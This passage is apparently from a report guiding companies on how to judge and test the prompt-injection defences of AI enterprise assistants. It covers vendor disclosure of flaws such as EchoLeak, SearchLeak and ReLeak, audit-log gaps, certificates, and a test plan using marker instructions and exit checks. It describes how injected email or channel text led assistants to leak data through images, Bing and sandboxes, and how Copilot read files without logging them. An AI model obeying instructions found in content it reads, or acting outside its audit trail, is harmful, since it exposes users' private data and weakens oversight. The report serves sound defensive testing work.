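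Google's research on testing is the most informative of the three, and Shi and colleagues published results that made Google look bad. But a customer can't apply results from a 2025 model to the current Gemini Enterprise. Microsoft has the most developed system for publishing flaws, which is partly why its failures are easy to study. Another vendor may have fewer published flaws only because it discloses fewer of them.

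### Flaws that customers never have to patch

When customers run software on their own machines, they have to install each update themselves, so the vendor can't repair a flaw without telling them. A cloud vendor makes the repair on its own servers, and customers may never notice. The Hacker News points out that Copilot administrators couldn't have patched or reconfigured the parts that failed in SearchLeak even if they had known about them.

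Cloud vendors traditionally kept quiet about such repairs. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed a cloud flaw to receive a CVE if customers or others had to act to fix it. Researchers disliked the silence. TechTarget reports that the security company Tenable accused Microsoft of patching a flaw without telling the company, and that Tenable's security chief cared more about openness than about how to catalogue cloud flaws.

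Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, promising in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even if customers didn't need to act. Under the CVE rules in force by then, the organisations that issue CVEs should assign one if a flaw could cause significant harm, or requires action or a risk assessment by someone other than the supplier.

Even when customers have nothing to install, they may need to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before the vendor fixed it. The dates below matter to that investigation because audit logs are kept for a limited time. Microsoft keeps Copilot's for up to 180 days under its standard licence and a year under its premium one, with an option to extend.

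| Flaw | Reported to vendor | Repaired | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| GeminiJack | 5 June 2025 | By November 2025 | 8 December 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Date not public; CVE number reserved 30 April 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 4 June 2026 by Microsoft, 15 June by Varonis |
| ReLeak | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | Sandbox 17 September, generated files 11 November, Bing images 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

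SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives the EchoLeak dates, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) gives the date Microsoft reserved the CVE number for SearchLeak, and Faisal gives the ReLeak dates. Microsoft may have received the SearchLeak report before or after it reserved the number.

When Cato published ReLeak on 3 December, a company with standard 180-day logging had records back to 6 June. It could check the period since Cato's reports, but not the spring. It also didn't know whether it needed to check the spring, because none of these dates shows when a flaw first appeared. Vendors should publish that date too, or say that they can't determine it.

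Microsoft closed the ReLeak sandbox flaw 28 to 50 days after the report and the Bing flaw after 87 to 109 days. Google took about five months to fix GeminiJack, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google confirmed receipt only in August, two months after Noma's report. Google had to separate two products, which is more work than a small code change. It is reasonable for a vendor to withhold details during such a repair, but much less so afterwards.

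Even a published CVE may contain very little. In its record for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft says that an attacker could disclose information over a network, that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that it knows of no exploitation. Microsoft does not mention mailboxes or say how long the flaw was open. On 7 May, it had published a record for a different Copilot flaw under the same title. According to Faisal, two of the three CVE numbers for ReLeak still had no public record when Cato announced the attacks. In both cases, customers learned most of what they needed from the researchers, who could have chosen not to publish.

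### Conflicting scores for SearchLeak

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" on its own severity scale but scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on the separate Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it a CVSS score of 7.5 (high). CVSS scores are calculated from answers to fixed questions about a flaw.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* traces the difference between the numbers to a single question, whether the victim has to do anything. With Microsoft's answers to the other questions, the CVSS formula reduces to:

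score = 3.60 + 4.57u, rounded up to one decimal place

Here u is 0.62 if the victim must act, which gives 6.43, and 0.85 if not, which gives 7.48. These round up to the published scores of 6.5 and 7.5. Microsoft's 6.5 is the better score because SearchLeak required a click.

CVSS scores don't measure what the example company stands to lose. CVSS has only three levels for loss of secrecy (none, low and high), so a flaw scores the same whether it exposes a warehouse worker's mailbox or the finance director's. This limit applies to both the 9.3 that RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists for EchoLeak and the 8.6 that Microsoft gave the ReLeak sandbox flaw. A company can use the scores to decide which flaw to investigate first, but it has to use its own permissions to estimate the damage.

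### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Companies use audit logs to find out who opened a file, for example after an employee leaves for a competitor. Microsoft says in its documentation that these logs record Copilot's activity automatically. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that when Copilot summarised a file, the log sometimes did not show that Copilot had read it.

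In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman says he reported the gap at once. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's case tracker still showed that the company was trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him to expect the full repair on 17 August. Korman says the gap could occur by accident, so any customer's log might be incomplete. He later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. That earlier disclosure may be why heise online's *AI assistant* says Microsoft knew for months, since Korman reported the gap only about six weeks before the repair.

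According to the replies Korman quotes, Microsoft first said it wouldn't issue a CVE because customers didn't need to take action. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft then explained that it had classed the flaw as "important", one level below "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft's second reason fits its 2024 policy, as Korman concedes. The rating is also defensible, since the gap didn't let anyone open a file they weren't already allowed to open. But the first reason is wrong about this flaw. Microsoft's repair made future logs complete but could not restore the missing entries. If the example company had cleared a departing employee in June because the log showed nothing, it now had reason to look again, and only the company could do that. The CVE rules mention a risk assessment by someone other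 than the supplier, which fits this case well.

Microsoft's 2024 policy lets customers filter out CVEs that require no action, so additional disclosures need not bury them in notices. Microsoft can also disclose faults less formally. When Copilot summarised confidential emails in January 2026, Microsoft acknowledged the fault in a service notice, which the UK's National Health Service reposted, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*. A similar notice about the audit log, with the affected dates, would have been enough. Instead, customers could find the gap in the press and in a database of AI incidents, where OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records it as a real risk with no reported harm.

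The repair worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an August test in which the log listed the files Copilot had consulted. The article adds that complete logs have a drawback, because in a lawsuit the other side may demand every file Copilot looked at, however briefly.

Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes another logging repair that did not last. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log four types of administrative change, including changes to an agent's login requirements. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, reported this on 2 September 2025 and confirmed in October that all four types were being logged. By 13 November, two were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for January, but in March 2026 its engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog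 still saw the events only some of the time. A vendor that announces a repair should also announce when the fault returns and acknowledge when it and the researcher disagree.

### Reports that vendors treat as expected behaviour

Vendors reject some injection reports because they don't consider the behaviour a flaw. Microsoft reasons that all text in a model's input is there to influence the output, so it counts an injection as a vulnerability only when the result is a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

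That is a sensible rule for deciding what engineers should repair, because without it anyone who got an assistant to write a silly poem could demand a fix. But it doesn't make clear how to treat false answers, such as a wrong delivery date.

PromptArmor reported that text in a public channel could make Slack's assistant leak private data. Slack first replied, in August 2024, that members can search public channels they have not joined, and that this was intended behaviour. Slack was correct about permissions, but PromptArmor's complaint was that the assistant followed instructions it found in those channels. Slack released a patch after PromptArmor published its findings.

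Bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, make similar distinctions. Google opened one for its AI products in October 2025. It pays for injections that leak data or make a product act against the user's wishes, but Google directs reports of jailbreaks and offensive answers to the ordinary feedback form. Google says those problems take long-term work across many reports, whereas a bounty suits flaws that engineers can repair one at a time. Prioritizing injections is reasonable for enterprise search, since a jailbreak gives an employee no new access to company files.

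Customers should check what a vendor's bug bounty covers before they are reassured by a short list of flaws. If the bounty excludes prompt injection, researchers have less reason to look for it. Products from one vendor may also fall under different programmes. Microsoft directs reports about Copilot to its AI bounty, but it rated Datadog's finding under its programme for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. Glean invites reports of vulnerabilities in its product, and buyers should ask whether an injection that slants an answer would qualify.

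A vendor is entitled not to pay for a report of behaviour it considers expected, but it should add each such decision to its public list of known limits so that customers know about the behaviour.

### Legal duties to report

Under European law, the duty to report a flaw usually depends on whether anyone has exploited it. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If an injection leaked the example company's customer records, the vendor would normally have to tell the company, and the company would have to tell the regulator. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the regulator deadline to 96 hours and requiring those reports only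 for high-risk breaches, so a company should check the current text before copying a deadline into a contract.

When researchers demonstrate a flaw using only their own accounts, they do not breach anyone else's data. The vendor can therefore fix the flaw without reporting it under Article 33, provided no attacker exploited it first. A vendor's statement that it has "no evidence of exploitation" offers little reassurance unless its logs would have shown a theft.

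Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of products with digital elements to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller report within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to function. It probably covers Copilot's servers where they support an installed app such as Outlook, but probably not an assistant that employees use only through a website, although the EU's NIS2 directive has separate incident reporting rules for cloud providers. All three ReLeak flaws were still open when the duty began, but Cato knew of no attacks that used them, so publication depended on Microsoft and Cato.

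Banks, insurers and other financial firms must also report major technology incidents to their supervisors under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The first notice is due within four hours of the firm classifying an incident as major and no more than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. The duty falls on the financial firm, but it needs prompt answers from the vendor to meet these deadlines. DORA therefore requires the firm's contracts with technology suppliers to include help during incidents, either free or at a price agreed beforehand.

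The example company is a wholesaler, so DORA doesn't cover it, and none of these laws would clearly have required Microsoft to tell the company about the audit log. The company therefore needs a contract term that requires disclosure. The vendor could agree to notify it within a few days of repairing any flaw that exposed its data or left its logs incomplete, and to state when the flaw began, when it ended and which records could show whether anyone exploited it.

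### Does disclosure help attackers?

Some disclosures help attackers. The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues used the filter's confidence score to improve each attempt, so a vendor that published such scores would make these attacks easier. Describing an unfixed route for data to leave the system would be worse.

General knowledge of the defences seems to help attackers much less. Participants in Microsoft's email contest knew which defences they faced and still failed almost every time. A serious attacker can also buy the assistant and experiment with it. Some details can't be kept secret, such as the list of permitted image servers, which the vendor has to send to every user's browser. Ravia may have made the leak through Bing easier to find by publishing Copilot's list, but Microsoft could also have used the published list to find it.

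The vendor can decide item by item, according to whether a customer or an attacker gains more.

| Who should see it | Items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Data path, models, exits, defaults, known limits, summary test results, bounty scope, and repaired flaws with their dates | Customers need these to choose a product and configure it, and attackers can discover most of them anyway |
| Customers under a confidentiality agreement | Full test reports, failure rates for each type of attack, and diagrams of internal services | Security staff can use them to judge the weak points, but they would also tell an attacker where to begin |
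| Nobody outside the vendor, apart from testers and authorities who need it | Working attack text, filter thresholds and scores, and details of unrepaired flaws | Customers can do little with them, while attackers could use them immediately |

The hardest disclosure decisions involve flaws that the vendor hasn't repaired but customers could avoid. While Microsoft worked on ReLeak from August to November 2026, it had a preview setting that kept outside email out of Copilot. A company that knew of the risk could have switched it on for its executives until the repair was complete. Microsoft could have recommended this by telling administrators only that it was repairing a flaw involving external email, without naming Bing, generated files or the sandbox. Attackers would have learned little, since EchoLeak had already shown that Copilot could be attacked through email. Vendors should give this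 kind of limited warning when the repair will take months and customers have a workable precaution.

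## How a customer can check the defences

The example company can check its vendor's disclosures by asking for certificates, reading outside testers' reports, running its own tests on the assistant and studying the logs.

### Ranking the evidence

Vendor statements are the weakest evidence because nobody outside the vendor has checked them. For example, Microsoft's promise about Copilot's code sandbox proved wrong. Statements are still worth collecting because a customer can test a precise one and write it into the contract.

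A security certificate involves an outside auditor, which makes it harder for a vendor to claim a control that doesn't exist. But auditors mostly examine how the vendor manages security and seldom test the product by attacking it.

A report from outside testers ranks higher if they attacked the platform themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes assessors who check a developer's own tests from those who apply independent methods. Both kinds of work count as third-party assessment, but an assessor who only checks the vendor's tests can easily miss anything the vendor forgot to test. The customer should ask which kind of assessment the report describes.

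A customer's own tests are the best evidence of whether the assistant is safe with that customer's connectors, permissions and licence. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, argues that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a customer has configured and controlled a system properly. AIUC is admitting a limit of its own product, since it runs a certificate itself.

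The company's tests are limited by the skill of its IT staff, who will try fewer and simpler attacks than a research team would. If one of their attacks works, the company certainly has a problem, but a better attacker may still succeed even if all of theirs fail, so a good outside report is also worth having.

Logs are the only evidence about real employees and real email. They are the best way to find out whether an attack has happened, but a poor way to predict whether one would work, because a month without alerts could mean either that there were no attacks or that they went unnoticed.

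### What the certificates require

| Certificate | What it covers | Does it require injection testing? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that the vendor has chosen to meet general security criteria | No, unless the vendor lists such tests among its controls | No interval set |
| ISO 27001 | The vendor's management of information security | No | No interval set |
| ISO 42001 | The vendor's management of AI | No | No interval set |
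| CSA STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor's own answers to a questionnaire | The vendor describes its testing, and no auditor checks | No interval set |
| CSA STAR for AI, Level 2 | An ISO or SOC 2 audit extended to AI controls | Yes, as part of independent penetration tests | "Periodic" |
| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of a particular AI agent | Yes | At least quarterly |

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion of a vendor's controls, based on criteria from the American accountants' professional body, AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023). The criteria don't define the controls themselves, as Colby explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023). A vendor's controls may include regular injection tests or never mention injection, so the customer has to read the list in the report. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover AI.

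ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates cover management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews a vendor uses to run its security or its AI work. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, ISO 42001 demonstrates that such a system exists. That is useful to know about a supplier, but a well-managed vendor can still sell a product that lacks a particular defence. For example, Glean lists SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for every deployment, including the base tier, which has no injection filter.

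STAR for AI builds on the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. At Level 1 the vendor fills in a questionnaire, and it can earn an extra badge if software validates the answers. At Level 2 an outside auditor takes part, and the Alliance tells auditors to verify that periodic independent penetration tests cover prompt injection and that the vendor has dealt with the findings. "Periodic" sets no deadline, so the customer should ask for the date of the last test. The matrix also requires an independent assessment every year, but the assessor can meet that requirement by reviewing controls without attempting any attacks.

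The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) has auditors score how maturely a vendor manages its controls. A high score is a good sign, but it doesn't mean that few attacks succeed. Buyers can easily check whether a listing is genuine, because the Alliance's *Submission Guide STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) requires the auditor to submit the certificate, and the listing appears in a public registry. Buyers should also check that the certificate covers the assistant they are buying and not just another of the vendor's services.

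AIUC-1 is the most demanding of these certificates on injection. Its July 2026 release calls for adversarial testing, including prompt injection, at least quarterly. It also calls for outside tests every three months of whether the agent's tools can exceed their authority. Accredited auditors examine the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. Vendors have to record the results of adversarial testing and fix problems according to their severity, but the requirement sets no maximum attack success rate, so some attacks may still succeed against a certified agent.

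AIUC acknowledges that it profits when companies adopt outside assurance. It also warns that if everyone relies on a few assessors or test methods, they may all share the same false confidence. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. The example company would learn almost nothing about the search assistant from a certificate for the vendor's customer service agent.

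Under the standard, vendors should also limit what they publish about system configurations and performance, which gives them an excuse to keep test results private. The company can respond by offering to read the results in confidence.

Quarterly testing could also leave a new model untested for almost three months if the vendor changes models the day after a test. A draft requirement from HITRUST, another certification body, calls for security assessments before each new model goes live and at least once a year. Its examples are poisoned training data and attacks that reconstruct private data from a model, so a vendor could satisfy it without testing for injection. The best schedule would include an injection test every quarter and another at every change of model.

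### What to ask about the Casaba test

Microsoft hired the security firm Casaba to test nine Copilot implementations across its office products. Microsoft says the testing looked for the ten AI risks on OWASP's list and for traditional flaws in the supporting infrastructure, and that it promptly resolved the findings. This is better evidence than a certificate, because outsiders examined the product for the right kind of flaw. But Microsoft's summary leaves out most of what a buyer needs. Customers can download the report from Microsoft's Service Trust Portal and look for the missing details there.

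The scope matters because Copilot is many products. Microsoft's summary doesn't name the nine implementations, so it's unclear whether they include enterprise search, file generation or the code sandbox, all of which researchers have used to get data out. The testers also had a lot to cover, with ten risks and the ordinary infrastructure. The company should check how many days they spent on indirect injection, whether they could adapt their attacks, and whether they tried to get data out or stopped once the model followed their instructions.

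The summary doesn't date the test either, so a reader can't tell whether Casaba tested Copilot before or after EchoLeak, or whether the features behind the ReLeak attacks existed yet. Copilot has no single version number to identify what was tested, so a useful report would give the test dates and name the model, the apps and the features switched on.

"Resolved" can mean that Microsoft repaired a flaw or that it closed the report as expected behaviour. The company should ask how many findings there were, how serious they were, which ones Microsoft decided to accept, and whether Casaba tested the repairs itself. If the report includes none of this information, the company should treat the Casaba test as a sign that Microsoft takes outside testing seriously, but should not rely on it to decide which mailboxes to connect. The Cloud Security Alliance also assigns customers the ongoing task of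 tracking the critical findings in a provider's audit reports and verifying that the fixes address their own use of the product.

### Ratings from security firms

Some security firms publish scores for other companies' assistants. Adversa AI sells AI security testing, so it gains when readers worry about the products it rates. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks* gives Copilot an overall score of 4.56, and its *Glean Agent Security Risks* gives Glean 3.89. Both ratings draw on vendors' documentation and published research, not on attacks that Adversa ran against the products.

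Adversa's scores are hard to interpret. It finds that Glean has a smaller attack surface, less potential for damage and stronger defences, so a lower overall score seems to mean less risk. Yet it labels Glean's score "Critical" and Copilot's "High". On monitoring, it gives Glean two points out of three for its audit logs, although it notes that Glean leaves customers to detect unusual agent behaviour. Copilot also has audit logs but gets zero because customers have to set up the detection themselves.

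That zero also looks harsh because *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) describes ready-made alerts for injection attempts in Copilot. Adversa AI is right that customers must first buy the appropriate Defender product and enable a connector. A more serious error is Adversa's claim that Copilot has no code sandbox by default, when the sandbox turned out to be one of the ways data could leave.

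The details are more useful than the totals, and a 0.67-point difference in score isn't a good reason to choose one product over another. Adversa AI reports that Glean's own code sandbox blocks outside network traffic by default, that changes to connected apps normally need the user's confirmation, and that nobody has published an outside test of the sandbox. The company could ask Glean about each of these points.

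### A test plan for the example company

The company should run its tests in a test tenant, a separate area of the product with its own accounts and no real data. The tenant needs the same settings and licence tier as the live one, and the vendor should confirm that both run the same software and model.

The tester creates two accounts, one for an invented account manager and one for a warehouse worker, also invented. The secrets are random code names that a model couldn't guess. Each location has a different one, so the tester can tell where a leak came from. The marker instructions are harmless commands with an obvious effect, such as adding an invented word to the answer.

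| Check | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission trimming | Puts secrets in files, emails and records that only the account manager can open, then asks for them from both accounts | The account manager gets every secret, and the warehouse worker gets no secret, summary or citation |
| Revoked access | Removes the account manager's access and keeps asking for the secrets | The secrets disappear within the vendor's stated delay and don't return |
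| Marker instructions | Places markers in outside emails and shared files, then asks ordinary questions about them | No marker changes an answer in 300 tries, and no action happens without approval |
| Exits | Asks for images, links, files and other outputs that point to a server the company controls | The server receives no request that the user didn't make or approve, during the chat or for a day afterwards |
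| Logs | Compares the tester's own notes with the vendor's records | Every question, item read, action and blocked attempt appears under the right account and time |

To test permissions, the tester should confirm that the account manager can find the secret as well as that the warehouse worker cannot. If neither account can find it, the software may not have indexed it yet, and the tester has learned nothing about permissions. The tester should repeat the check for every connector and every way of granting access, such as by name, through a group or through a shared link. A customer database that uses one service account for everybody should fail immediately.

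**Revocation.** Each attempt needs a new chat, because an old one may still contain the secret. The tester should remove the account manager's access to one file directly and to another by taking them out of a group, since the software may apply the two changes at different speeds. If the vendor doesn't say how long revocation takes, the company should set its own limit before the test, perhaps four hours for salary files, so that the result doesn't influence the limit.

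An email with a marker should also contain an ordinary fact, such as an invented delivery date, and the tester should ask about that fact. If the answer gives the date without the marker's effect, the model has read the email and ignored the instruction. If neither appears, the filter or the search probably left the email out, so the result is not evidence of the model's resistance. The tester should also send similar emails without markers and count how many of their dates are missing from the answers, because a filter that drops every outside email would otherwise pass the test.

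To test an exit, the tester can ask for the output openly, without hiding any instructions, because a fixed block should work no matter who asked. Each output needs its own address, so that the server's records show which output caused a request. The tester should first open one address in an ordinary browser to confirm that the server is recording. If the model refuses to produce an address, that exit remains untested. The day's wait allows for background processing, which delayed one of the ReLeak leaks by up to eight minutes.

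This check covers only direct requests. It would have missed EchoLeak and SearchLeak, in which the data left through Microsoft services that the browser was allowed to contact. A customer can't reasonably be expected to find every such service, so it should ask the vendor which of the vendor's services fetch outside addresses and how the vendor tests them.

The tester should write down each event as it happens, then compare these notes with the platform's log. This comparison could have revealed the gap that Korman found in Copilot's log.

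If a connector fails the permission or exit checks, the company should keep it switched off until it is repaired, then test it again. The decision takes more judgment when a marker works, because the risk depends on what the assistant can do. If the assistant can only search and its exits are closed, the main danger is a wrong answer, and the company may accept that risk for some staff. If it can also send mail or change records, the company should withdraw that access until a person must approve every action.

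### How many tries are enough

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% confidence bound of 3/n given earlier still allows a success rate of up to 1%. At that rate, an outsider who emailed 100 employees would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

The tester needs 3,000 clean tries to lower the bound to 0.1%. At two minutes each, 300 tries take 10 hours by hand and 3,000 take 100, so a larger test needs automation. Microsoft offers a free toolkit for this called PyRIT. It is meant for organisations testing their own AI systems, and using it doesn't give anyone permission to test a vendor's.

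The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one success and about 6.3/n after two, so two successes in 300 tries are consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.1%. The tester should report every success, even if the vendor says it has fixed the cause, and then start a new series of tries.

The tries also have to be independent. If a tester writes ten emails and sends each one 30 times, that makes 300 tries, but effectively only ten if success depends mainly on the wording. Even if all ten wordings fail, as many as 26% of similar wordings could still work (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). A much better test uses 300 different emails, each sent once, and varies the language, the file type and the attack's position in the text.

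Even then, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, no matter how many are tried. Suppose one wording in a thousand works every time. A random sample of 300 wordings has a 74% chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰), and in that case the tester would report a clean result. An attacker who finds that wording can then use it on everyone.

A fixed block needs fewer tries because the same rule should apply to the same output every time. If the company tests six exits in each of three apps, it has 18 cases, and a few repeats of each will catch faults in timing or differences between servers. Another 300 tries of the same case would add almost nothing, so the tester should spend that time on a new file format or another app.

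A smaller set of markers is enough to notice when the defences have become much worse. If a new model raised the attack success rate from near zero to 5%, 100 tries would show at least one success 99% of the time. They would catch a rise to 1% only 63% of the time, so the company should repeat the full test after a major change.

### Watching the logs

After the assistant goes live, the logs are the company's main source of new evidence. Nakibly describes one Copilot log field that marks attacks typed by the user and another that marks instructions found in a SharePoint file and includes a reference to the file. Defender can also raise an alert when an attempt comes from a risky user, network address or session. Nakibly's 2025 description covers injections from SharePoint files but not from email, so the company should check whether its marker emails appear in the current version's logs.

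Alerts about risky users work better for jailbreaks than for indirect injection. When the account manager's assistant reads an outsider's malicious email, her session looks normal because she is a trusted employee on her usual laptop. Adversa AI identifies the same limitation. Security staff should therefore also group flagged items by author. Messages from one outside sender that trigger the filter in a dozen mailboxes are a much stronger warning than a single alert about any of the recipients.

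A useful record lets an investigator reconstruct what the assistant did. AIUC recommends keeping the inputs and outputs, the retrieved content, each tool call and its results, the permissions used and any human approvals. It advises against relying on the model's explanation of its reasoning, which may not match what the system did.

Some customers, including those on Glean's base tier, will have logs but no injection alerts. They can still search the logs for unusual activity, such as an assistant that reads 500 customer records to answer a question about one delivery.

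The company can also add an invented customer to its live customer database, with an email address that nobody else knows, and monitor that address. If a message arrives there, somebody has probably taken the record. This costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on the vendor's logs, but it works only if the thief uses the address. The company should tell its sales staff to leave the invented customer off their mailing lists.

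### Contract terms that make checking possible

Vendors have understandable reasons to restrict testing. A test can look like an attack, and a large automated one may slow the service for other customers. But a ban on testing would leave the example company unable to check the controls that protect its data. The company should get written permission before it starts, because a vendor that mistakes the test for an attack might suspend the account.

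A customer also can't always tell which defence stopped a marker. If it was the model, a change of model could remove the protection. The customer needs either logs that show which defence acted or a vendor willing to explain its tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance says service agreements should cover subjects including change management, logging, incident communication and the right to audit. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has auditors confirm that contracts state the customer's audit requirements for vendors. Covering these subjects is a good start, but a clause that promises only "appropriate logging" would be hard to enforce, so the customer could ask for more specific terms.

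| Term | What the vendor would agree to |
|---|---|
| Permission to test | Let the company run manual and automated tests with invented data in its own tenant, within an agreed daily limit and after two working days' notice, without suspending its account |
| Notice of changes | Give 14 days' notice before changing the model, adding a tool or exit, or weakening a default, and report emergency changes within one working day |
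| Log access | Record retrieved items, tool calls, approvals and blocked attempts, keep the records for a year, and let the company export them |
| Audit rights | Share full outside test reports in confidence, and admit an independent assessor if the reports leave an important question open |
| Retesting | Repeat injection and exit tests every quarter and after each major change, share the results, and let the company check repairs |

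The notice term needs an exception for emergencies, because a vendor under attack should be able to update its filter at once. It also needs a threshold, because vendors adjust their products constantly and customers would soon stop reading notices about every small change. AIUC lists many changes that might justify a new assessment, including changes to the model, standing instructions, retrieval sources, tools, permissions and logging. If the customer can show that the rest hasn't changed, AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts. A customer of a cloud assistant usually can't show that without the vendor's help, so the vendor should state in the notice which controls the change affects.

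Audit rights are the hardest contract term to win. A vendor with thousands of customers can't let each of them send an inspector, and an inspection could expose other customers' data. AIUC notes that the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for financial firms discusses pooled audits, in which several customers share one assessment. That would cost each customer less and spare the vendor repeated visits. The participating customers should choose the assessor and the questions, since an audit designed by the vendor would miss the same problems as the vendor's own tests.

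If the vendor will agree to only two terms, the company should choose permission to test and notice of changes. It can then find many faults itself and will know when to test again. Audit rights are less useful to a company without the staff to exercise them.

### Customers with no bargaining power

A firm with 20 employees will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract, but it can read the terms before buying. If they don't clearly allow testing, it can ask the vendor's support team for written permission to test with two accounts and a few invented files. The permission and revocation checks are little more than ordinary use of the product. Marker instructions and automated tests are more likely to break a rule, so the firm shouldn't run them unless the terms or the vendor allow it.

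With permission, one person can carry out a small version of the plan in a day. Even if thirty marker tries are all clean, attacks could still succeed nearly 10% of the time, so a test of this size can expose a very poor defence but can't show that the assistant is safe. The exit checks are a better use of limited time, because a single unexpected request proves that an exit is open.

The firm can also use evidence that others have produced. It can look up a vendor's answers in the STAR registry, download outside test reports, and read researchers' accounts of past flaws. A trade association or a reseller with many customers may be able to get answers to questions that the vendor would ignore from one small buyer, or organise a pooled audit.

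The firm protects itself best by controlling what it connects to the platform. It can leave write access off, keep payroll files out of the index, fix its file permissions and, where the product allows, exclude outside email for the people with the most sensitive access. It can start with an internal handbook and add a mailbox only after the platform passes the checks. If the vendor won't say whether outside images load or how quickly a change to revoke access takes effect, the firm can test both itself or buy from a vendor that answers.
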